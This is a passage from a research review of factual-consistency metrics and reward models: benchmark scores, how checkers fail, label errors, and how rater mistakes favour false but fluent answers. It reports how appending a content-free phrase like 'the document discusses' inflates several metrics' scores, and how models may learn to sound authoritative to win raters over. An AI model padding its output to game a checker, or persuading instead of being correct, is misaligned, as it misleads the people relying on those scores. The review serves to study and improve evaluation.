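| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| GauntletScore (own report) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |

The differences in average score mean little because Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% interval about two points wide for their own score. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6 and the full system scored 80.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The labels are public, so any of these models could have seen them in training.

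Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. One of the two decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepts 89% of supported claims but catches only 67% of unsupported ones. On the CNN summaries it accepts 97% and catches 37%. The unsupported summaries are usually several sentences long with one wrong detail, and the model reads each summary as a whole. GauntletScore catches 58%, partly because it checks the sentences separately. SummaC had found five years earlier that this helps. The test has only 57 unsupported CNN summaries, so the 37% and 58% figures are rough.

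The same strictness makes GauntletScore worse on claims from Wikipedia. It accepts only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, while the decision model alone accepts 88%. AI agents read a sample of its WiCE errors, with no human check, and found that most of its own mistakes came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or objecting to a trivial missing detail. GauntletScore is more sensitive than the decision model to both false details and harmless changes of wording.

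False alarms matter even more when most claims are supported. In RAGTruth, the benchmark's largest dataset, 15,102 of 16,371 claims are supported. The decision model does well there, accepting 92.7% of the supported claims and catching 78.9% of the unsupported ones. But it still flags about 1,100 supported claims while catching about 1,000 real errors, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms.

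### What every method assumes

All of these methods treat the source as correct, so they don't penalize a summary for repeating the source's mistakes. FActScore and its successors, which are meant to measure factuality, in practice measure agreement with Wikipedia or with whatever pages a search returns.

These metrics also assume that the checker has the relevant passage. This is easy to arrange for a short news story. For a long report or the whole web, a program has to find the passage, and it may miss it or return one about another person with the same name. If the search finds the evidence for 90% of true claims and the checker accepts 89% of those, the system confirms only about 80% of true claims and wrongly rejects the rest.

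LLM-AggreFact doesn't test how well a system finds evidence, because it supplies the document with each claim, and Hobbs and Hinson switched off their system's web search for the test. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) criticizes fact-checking research in general for mostly testing the final verdict and neglecting claim extraction and the search for evidence.

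Niwa, Yamada and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) that a score also depends on which questions the claims answer, the conditions for judging them and the sources that count as evidence. They fixed all three for 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six language models they tested were less accurate at checking claims that directly answered the question than supplementary ones. An average over all the claims doesn't show this difference, even though the direct answer is usually what the reader wants.

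## Tests of where source-checking metrics fail

A source-checking metric can agree fairly well with human labels for the wrong reasons, so Ramprasad and Wallace tested what affects the scores of six metrics. These were a question-answering metric (QuestEval), an entailment metric (the version of SummaC that sorts its values into bins), three models trained for the task (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score a summary's consistency with its source.

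### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace first built a deliberately shallow classifier, a small neural network that receives only a few measurements of each summary. These include how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, how similar its sentence embeddings are to the source's, how many of its words are new, and how much it condenses the source. They trained the network on human labels, mostly for older summaries, and then applied it to a separate set of texts, mostly written by large language models.

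The 20% of summaries on which the classifier was least confident counted as medium difficulty. The rest counted as easy if the classifier had labelled them correctly and hard if it had not. All six metrics did best on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the medium ones, while the other four declined less on those but still did poorly on the hard ones. Ramprasad and Wallace take this as a sign that the metrics rely on surface features.

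Some of that drop would occur with any metric, because wrong human labels are concentrated among the hard cases. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, the rate *TRUE* found in a random sample of its own data, and that the shallow classifier classifies about 75% of summaries correctly, with mistakes independent of the label errors. The classifier will disagree with the label on 30% of summaries, and the label will be wrong in a quarter of those cases. Where the two agree, only about 4% of labels will be wrong, so even a perfect metric would appear to do much worse on the hard cases.

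### Corrections and harmless edits

The next test avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. It uses GenAudit, a collection of summaries by language models in which people corrected the factual errors with as few changes as possible. Each original therefore differs from its correction in little besides the errors. Ramprasad and Wallace also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in eight other ways that should not affect their consistency, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms and reordering sentences.

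QuestEval and SummaC scores did not rise meaningfully when people removed errors from summaries. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were very sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after the corrections. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores while its scores stayed fairly steady after the other edits.

One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place. This often raised SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores at least as much as correcting the error did. Averaging over sentences probably explains part of this, because it dilutes the effect of an error.

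MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores to sentences that were reworded with negation but kept their meaning. In one example, a sentence saying that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was changed to say that they did not realise the test was not on that day, which is clumsier but means the same thing.

### Adding a sentence that claims nothing

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores deliberately. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries on each metric. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a full sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

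On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. **Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors.** The rise was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

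Ramprasad and Wallace picked the examples below to illustrate the effect. The last column, added here for comparison, is a simple average of the two separate scores.

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
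| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is just the average. The phrase gets a nearly perfect score because nothing in the source conflicts with it, and this raises the average for the whole summary. AlignScore and SummaC scores rose by more than averaging can explain. In the AlignScore example, a release date for the PlayStation 4 would fail a cut-off of 0.5 by itself but pass with the phrase attached.

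One objection is that nobody designed these metrics for summaries with a stray fragment at the end, so their behaviour on such inputs tells us little about normal use. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present the metrics as suitable for any document and any summary, so it is unclear what a normal input would be. Their reply seems stronger for the wording than for the fragment, because the word pairs came from real summaries that had scored well, and language models do write sentences about what "the document discusses". But few real summaries end in half a sentence, so the effect on ordinary output could be smaller.

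### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examines how much metrics of similar accuracy agree. Godbole and Jia ran gpt-4-turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, splitting one dataset into its four original parts for a total of 14. The two best checkers, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and gpt-4-turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%.

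The two checkers had similar averages but flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported, and on nine they agreed on fewer than 65%. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a summariser gets wrong could therefore reach a different conclusion with each checker.

Checkers also differ in the hallucination rates they report. On one set of dialogue summaries, gpt-4-turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but gpt-4-turbo underestimated the rate of remaining errors by 12.3 percentage points and MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. If one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary count as unfaithful, the estimates are 18.3 points too low and 21.2 points too high. On the parts of RAGTruth, the checkers mostly overestimated the rates, so a user who finds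 a metric lenient on one dataset can't apply the same correction everywhere.

The checkers ranked systems more accurately than one might expect from these figures. Godbole and Jia report that gpt-4-turbo compared 26% of pairs of systems incorrectly and MiniCheck 20%, but the mistakes were about whether a difference was statistically significant. Neither checker ever rated a system significantly better when people had found it significantly worse.

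They also tested a repair that needs human labels for only one system's outputs. The developer moves the checker's cut-off until its hallucination rate for that system matches the rate from the human labels. Using the same cut-off on five other systems reduced the average error in the estimated rate on all four parts of RAGTruth, for example from 14.4 to 3.4 points on question answering. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy instead increased the error on all four. This is probably because balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones, which favours a cut-off with many false alarms.

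Another correction solves the earlier formula for reported hallucination rates for the true rate h, given the reported rate r:

$$h = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

This needs reliable estimates of c (the share of errors caught) and f (the false-alarm rate). Godbole and Jia tried estimating both from the system with the fewest hallucinations, but it produced hardly any unsupported claims for measuring c. The average error on news summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6 as a result.

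### Copied wording and distant evidence

To see how wording affects the verdicts, Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also accepted fewer supported claims when overlap was low. The checkers are therefore likely to miss a single wrong word in a copied sentence, and they are more likely to reject an accurate claim if it paraphrases the source.

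Claims with little overlap may differ in other ways, such as requiring more inference, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Ramprasad and Wallace come closer by changing the wording of the same summary, and their results are consistent with this comparison.

Checkers that split the source into chunks can miss support spread over distant parts of it, just as SummaC can miss support spread over several sentences. Let O(d, c) be the share of the word pairs in claim c that occur in document d, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the chunks. Godbole and Jia calculated

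$$D = O(d,c) - \max_k O(d_k,c)$$

which is above zero when the claim's word pairs come from more than one chunk. They then ran the large MiniCheck twice, once on whole documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens. Among claims with D above zero, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Among claims with D equal to zero, less than 10% of verdicts changed on nine of the 11.

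### Long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the editing test on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and collections of computer science papers. The sources averaged between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o edited the human-written summaries in seven ways, including paraphrasing, shortening and "logically equivalent" negation. AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck and two versions of SummaC then scored the results, along with BARTScore, which measures the probability that the language model BART assigns to a summary given its source.

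The edits affected the legal summaries most. The table gives average scores for these.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Synonyms | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, version with bins | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
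| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Mujahid and colleagues conclude that MiniCheck and UniEval are the most robust of the six but both fail on negation. The negated summaries may not be a fair test, however, because an entailment classifier labeled 54% to 68% of their sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that checking single sentences can flag negations that are harmless in the summary as a whole. But in the example they print, the edit changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not.

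If many of the negated summaries are false, they accidentally test whether the metrics detect errors. MiniCheck and UniEval would pass, since negation cut their scores by about half while paraphrasing changed them by at most 0.04. AlignScore would look worse, because its average on the science fiction summaries rose slightly with negation, from 0.18 to 0.20. It is also uncertain how many of the negated summaries in Ramprasad and Wallace's study are false, because they used a similar prompt and checked only some of the results by hand.

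UniEval was among the least steady metrics on both the legal and the science fiction summaries, measured by the average size of the change in score, ignoring direction so that rises and falls don't cancel out. Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no human judgements of the summaries' accuracy. Also, a metric that gave every text 0.8 would pass most of the tests.

The amount of source text a metric receives can affect its score more than any of the rewordings. For most of the metrics, a program finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gives them to the metric along with their neighbours. AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries was 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. People wrote these summaries, so most of the low scores are probably false alarms. Both versions of SummaC compare single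 sentences, so their scores changed little.

General claims that resembled many parts of the source also tended to score lower in the legal and science fiction summaries. In the computer science collections, general claims often scored higher, perhaps because several papers repeated them.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, measured accuracy on long documents against human labels from eight datasets. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 64.1% when it read the full source, where guessing gets 50%. MiniCheck reached 63.3% when it checked each document or section separately and kept the highest score, but 59.6% with its usual fixed-length chunks. These figures are well below the 77.4% that MiniCheck averaged in Godbole and Jia's study. The two studies' datasets differ in more than length, so length may not account for the whole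 gap.

GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on the order of the documents. With one collection of news stories, moving the most relevant story from a random position to the top raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.0%. That collection has only 90 examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Wan and colleagues recommend checking each document separately, which makes the order irrelevant and lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

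*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) found that, on four long-document datasets, advanced checkers catch more of the errors in older summaries but still produce false alarms and have trouble with fine-grained errors.

### When the judge already knows the answer

GPT-4o-mini was the least affected by harmless edits and empty phrases, though general-purpose language models can still be misled by their own knowledge. MiniCheck looks like the best of the smaller metrics, provided that it gets enough of the source and the summary isn't padded.

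Ramprasad and Wallace tested source-checking metrics with ConflictBank, which pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false variants, each accompanied by an altered article that supports it. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was a genuine article. This rose to 3.1% when the source was an altered article, so that the supported claim was false and the unsupported one true.

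The judge still scored the supported claim at least as high as the unsupported one in about 97% of cases. But the average gap between their scores narrowed significantly, which matters to anyone who accepts summaries above a fixed score. Ramprasad and Wallace advise caution with myths, fiction and recently changed facts. For example, a news report about a newly elected mayor may conflict with what the judge learned about the previous one.

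Summaries that add true facts missing from the source are a more everyday version of the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) inserted short descriptions into correct summaries. If the source mentions Belfast without saying where it is, "a city of the United Kingdom" is true but unsupported, while "a city in America" is both unsupported and false. Judges had to classify each of 1,336 summaries as having a true addition, a false addition or neither. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the three categories, was 0.461, compared with 0.318 for random guessing.

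The true additions were the hardest to detect. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, the model had reported no hallucination because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added text came from the source. Asking it to reason step by step made it miss more of the true additions. Having it look up evidence in the source and in a separate collection of facts corrected up to 11 of the 19 mistakes. Larger models were generally better, but the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, was not reliably better than the 32-billion one.

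These additions all take the same grammatical form, as Qi and colleagues point out, and sorting them into three categories is harder than answering the usual yes-or-no question. Many readers also wouldn't mind if a summary added where Belfast is. The result matters more in tasks such as summarising a patient's notes, where a plausible detail from general medical knowledge may not be true of the patient.

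### Errors in the labels

*TRUE* had found that many apparent mistakes of older metrics were due to wrong human labels. Wrong labels also make LLM judges look worse than they are. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from the QAGS study and the 1,600 in SummEval. Each model had to explain its verdict and quote the first unsupported passage it found. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree.

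| Accuracy | QAGS, original labels | QAGS, revised labels | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, revised labels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. The SummEval accuracies are estimates because the reviewers checked only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries, and Atasoy and colleagues assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

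The revised figures probably make the models look better than they are. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. When they couldn't agree, the models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes that settled the label. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the label and both models agreed, so any mistake all three shared went uncorrected.

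Still, even a modest share of wrong labels has a large effect. If a judge is right with probability a, a share e of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, a judge that is right 96% of the time scores 86.8%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8, and even a perfect judge can't score above 90%.

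Godbole and Jia point out that their results assume accurate labels, and suggest using strong checkers to find the doubtful ones. That would save a lot of human work, but the corrected labels could favour the checkers used to find them.

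## How preference labels let factual errors into a reward model

Wrong human labels do more harm to a reward model than to a source-checking metric. They make the metric look worse in a test, but the reward model learns from them which responses to reward. If raters choose false responses over true ones often enough, the reward model will score the false ones higher even when its training works perfectly.

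### From choices to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two responses' rewards, written r, into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs, where x is the prompt and y a response:

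$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 lower. Training therefore adjusts the rewards most on pairs where they contradict the label.

Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a share f of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when

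$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The gap in reward between two responses thus reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A clumsy opening that nearly everybody dislikes can lower a response's reward more than a wrong drug dose that few people notice.

The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that instructions to raters often don't specify the criteria, so the reward model has to learn them implicitly. If the chosen response is true, longer and better organised, the label is consistent with rewarding any of those qualities. Training can separate them only if it includes pairs where they conflict, such as a short true answer and a long false one, and only if raters choose the true answer. Even then, the model combines all the qualities into a single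 score, so good organisation can make up for a false claim.

### When raters miss the error

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. One answer is true, and the other is false but reads more smoothly. A rater notices the error with probability p and then chooses the true answer. A rater who doesn't notice it chooses the smoother, false answer with probability q. The false answer therefore wins with probability

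$$(1-p)\,q$$

If p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An accurately fitted reward model then scores the false answer ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 higher. The true answer gets the higher reward only if (1 − p)q is below one half, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

For q = 0.8, raters have to notice the error more than 37.5% of the time. The table shows the false answer's lead in reward for other values.

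| Raters who notice the error | No difference in style (q = 0.5) | Smoother false answer (q = 0.8) | Much smoother false answer (q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | +0.94 | +1.77 |
| 30% | −0.62 | +0.24 | +0.69 |
| 50% | −1.10 | −0.41 | −0.10 |

In the first column, the true answer always wins, even if only one rater in ten notices the error. Inattentive raters weaken the reward for truth, but they reverse it only when the false answer has some other advantage.

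Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only measures the false answer's 56% win rate more precisely. A majority vote of three independent raters makes the problem worse, since the false answer then wins 59% of the time and its lead grows to 0.36. Voting amplifies the typical rater's tendency, so it helps only where that rater is right more often than wrong.

### How much factual errors count in quality scores

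Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured which errors affect people's overall judgement of a response. Four language models of the time wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and human-written references made up a fifth set. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 of these outputs for ten types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
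- poor grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by claiming to be a person
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, which for a summary means being unfaithful to the article
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression to predict these scores from the error marks. This method gives each type of error a weight, the number of points it takes off the score, and sets the weakest to zero. Six of the ten types got a weight above zero, and the other four were the rarest. Refusal had by far the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

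The method itself doesn't explain why factual errors count for so little. In its usual form, and if the errors are unrelated to each other, a Lasso regression reduces each weight by about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where α is a penalty, here 0.01, and π is the share of outputs with the error. Crowdworkers marked refusals in about 1.9% of outputs and factual errors in 6.0%, so the reduction is about 0.54 points for refusals and only 0.18 for factual errors. Refusal came out on top in spite of this handicap. The same formula means that an error found in 1% of outputs gets no weight unless it costs about a full point, so the zeros say little about harmful content or bad grammar.

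There are two better reasons to be cautious about the regression. First, the yes-or-no marks don't record how serious an error is, and a refusal makes the whole response useless, whereas one wrong date may not. Second, the marks for factual errors were less reliable, with agreement between crowdworkers of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random mistakes in the marks pull a weight towards zero, so real factual errors may matter somewhat more to raters than the regression suggests.

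Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes were systematic. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response the same model wrote for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently made them assume that the facts were wrong too.

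The order of the questions also affected the scores. Crowdworkers who checked a response for errors before scoring it gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error. Asking raters to look for false claims first may therefore be a simple way to make their preferences depend more on the facts, although the study didn't test this by training a reward model on the two sets of scores.

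### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of them themselves as the "expert" comparison. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the crowdworkers' rate by the experts' rate.

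| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

**Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, but the experts found twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones.** The cautious responses were often shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The pattern was the same for inconsistency, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of authoritative responses and the experts in 19.3%.

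If crowdworkers never raised a false alarm, the ratio would equal the share of false responses they caught, which is p in the illustration. If they raised any, the true share would be lower than the ratio. With p = 0.21 and q = 0.8, the false answer wins 63% of comparisons, and with p = 0.09 it wins 73%. These crowdworkers had instructions to look for factual errors and check them on Wikipedia or Google. People who only choose the better response probably notice fewer errors.

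Each of the experts' rates is uncertain by around ten percentage points, because the 300 outputs were spread over five instructions, or about 60 for each. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is still too large for sampling error to explain. However, Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity had one of 0.53. The study can't establish whether assertive wording raises the score or whether good responses also sound assertive. Its design probably raised the correlation for assertiveness, because the hidden instructions made the responses vary more in tone than they normally would, and the question about tone asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was. A product description is supposed to be persuasive, so a rater who rewards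 persuasiveness there isn't making a mistake.

Reward models trained on such judgements may score answers higher for sounding confident, and a policy may then learn to convince raters instead of being right. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence of this. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not be the cause.

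### Citations that nobody checks

Citations should make errors easier to notice, but only if raters open them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared two chatbots with web search. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula so that the probability of a vote depends on differences in the responses' length and number of citations, as well as on which chatbots are competing. A positive coefficient for a feature means that people tend to choose the response with more of it. The coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for number of citations.

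For 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model fitted to these votes would therefore learn to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters may have preferred responses with many irrelevant citations for other reasons, and the language model may have misjudged some pages. Even so, if voters had regularly checked the sources, the first two coefficients should have been much further apart.

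### Expert raters

Hou and colleagues studied how researchers chose between answers to scientific questions when they could look at the cited sources. In 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, a response with more citations was slightly less likely to win, after allowing for length, content and the variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two responses' citation counts lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The public preferred responses with more citations in *Search Arena*, but the questions, chatbots and statistical controls also differed, so expertise may not explain the opposite results.

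In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by researchers with PhD-level training, some responses had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited. One standard deviation more of these mismatches lowered a response's chance of winning by 10.1 points. One standard deviation more length raised it by 21.4 points, so length affected even these researchers' choices about twice as much as the mismatches did. Raters can spot a mismatch without reading any sources, so the penalty is weak evidence that they check claims. Hou and colleagues warn that experts take shortcuts too.

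Experts don't always agree with each other either. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for prompts with images, describes agreement between its expert annotators as a significant challenge. Telling them to focus on major errors and omissions was a key improvement. This makes labels more consistent, but annotators may then not penalize a response for a small false detail.

### Fact-checking tools for human raters

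Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, come close to measuring p directly. They had GPT-4o mini write two similar answers to each of 100 factual questions and inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer in each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie on average. When they chose an answer, they picked the more accurate one 76.8% of the time.

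That makes about 63% right choices, 19% wrong ones and 18% ties. Since the two answers were alike in style, a rater who missed the errors would probably have picked either one equally often. If so, another 19% of choices were lucky guesses, and raters noticed something wrong in the remaining 44% of cases. This is above the 37.5% needed in the illustration when q = 0.8, so the true answer would get a slightly higher reward. The true answer would lose if the false one were so much smoother that about nine in ten of the raters who missed the errors chose it. The 44% would also be lower if the false answer had only one error or a more assertive tone.

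Better tools might raise labelers' accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to judge 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Working alone, people were right 75.1% of the time, while a fact-checking model with web search was right 87.7% of the time. Taking a majority vote, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised people's accuracy only to 80.6%. If raters' errors were independent, a majority vote of five people who were each right 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time, so people evidently tend to go wrong on the same sentences.

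Jain and colleagues got the best results by using the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and giving the remaining 280 sentences to people. This brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people could also see the model's search results and the passages it had selected.

When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they did better than unaided raters on sentences the model had judged correctly, but significantly worse on those it had misjudged. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the correctly judged sentences and did no harm on the others.

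But the benefit didn't last. In a later round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy without help on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output with the model's confidence now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

These raters judged one sentence at a time and had no reason to consider style. A rater comparing two long responses must check many more claims and weigh other qualities, so the same tools may improve preference labels less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to that situation. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, mostly information seeking, maths, code and specialist knowledge, people helped by language models agreed with an earlier set of human labels 87% of the time, compared with 81% for people without help. On subjective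 pairs the figures were 77% and 76%. Help therefore made more difference when answers could be checked, although some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the earlier labels.

### Labels from language models

Developers also use language models to label preference pairs, which is cheaper and avoids annotator fatigue. Findeis and colleagues tested several of these models on their 100 pairs. With a simple prompt asking for the better text, GPT-4o chose the more accurate answer 63% of the time, less often than people did. Splitting each answer into separate facts, checking them by web search and giving the model the results raised this to 81%.

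A longer prompt that asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first did nearly as well without any search, at 78%, and adding the fact check brought it to 80%. With only 100 pairs, that two-point difference is too small to show that the fact check helped. Giving GPT-4o a search tool without the step-by-step procedure didn't noticeably improve its choices either. Findeis and colleagues used models that are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

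Language models also respond to signs of quality that have little to do with truth. Hou and colleagues tested four models as judges on the researchers' comparisons. None significantly penalised mismatched citations, though the researchers had, and three favoured longer responses. Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists while leaving the text of the answers unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong past years made the judges less likely to choose the response, but replacing them with impossible future years had a smaller effect on every judge. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the sources, so they had no direct way to check the past years or the addresses.

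Another approach is to have a language model label separate qualities and derive the preference from those labels, which keeps a record of why one response won. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for answers to legal questions, and compares the labels of four language models to see how far they depend on the choice of judge. On faithfulness, two judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of responses were labelled fully supported, so judges would agree 74.7% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

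$$\kappa = \frac{0.843-0.747}{1-0.747} = 0.38$$

The corresponding figures were 0.77 for correctness, 0.72 for completeness and almost 1 for answer behaviour, so the judges agreed least on faithfulness.

Even so, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred response when the judge changed, and only 1.2% reversed. Many pairs may have depended mainly on qualities that are easier to judge. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because language models can make the same mistakes. If all four judges accept a true statement that the retrieved documents don't support, as GPT-4o often did in Qi and colleagues' test, the reward model will learn from a wrong label despite their agreement.

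## How well reward models pick the factually correct answer

Raters who overlook errors can teach a reward model to score a false answer above a true one. Benchmarks with one accurate response to each prompt measure how often reward models make this mistake.

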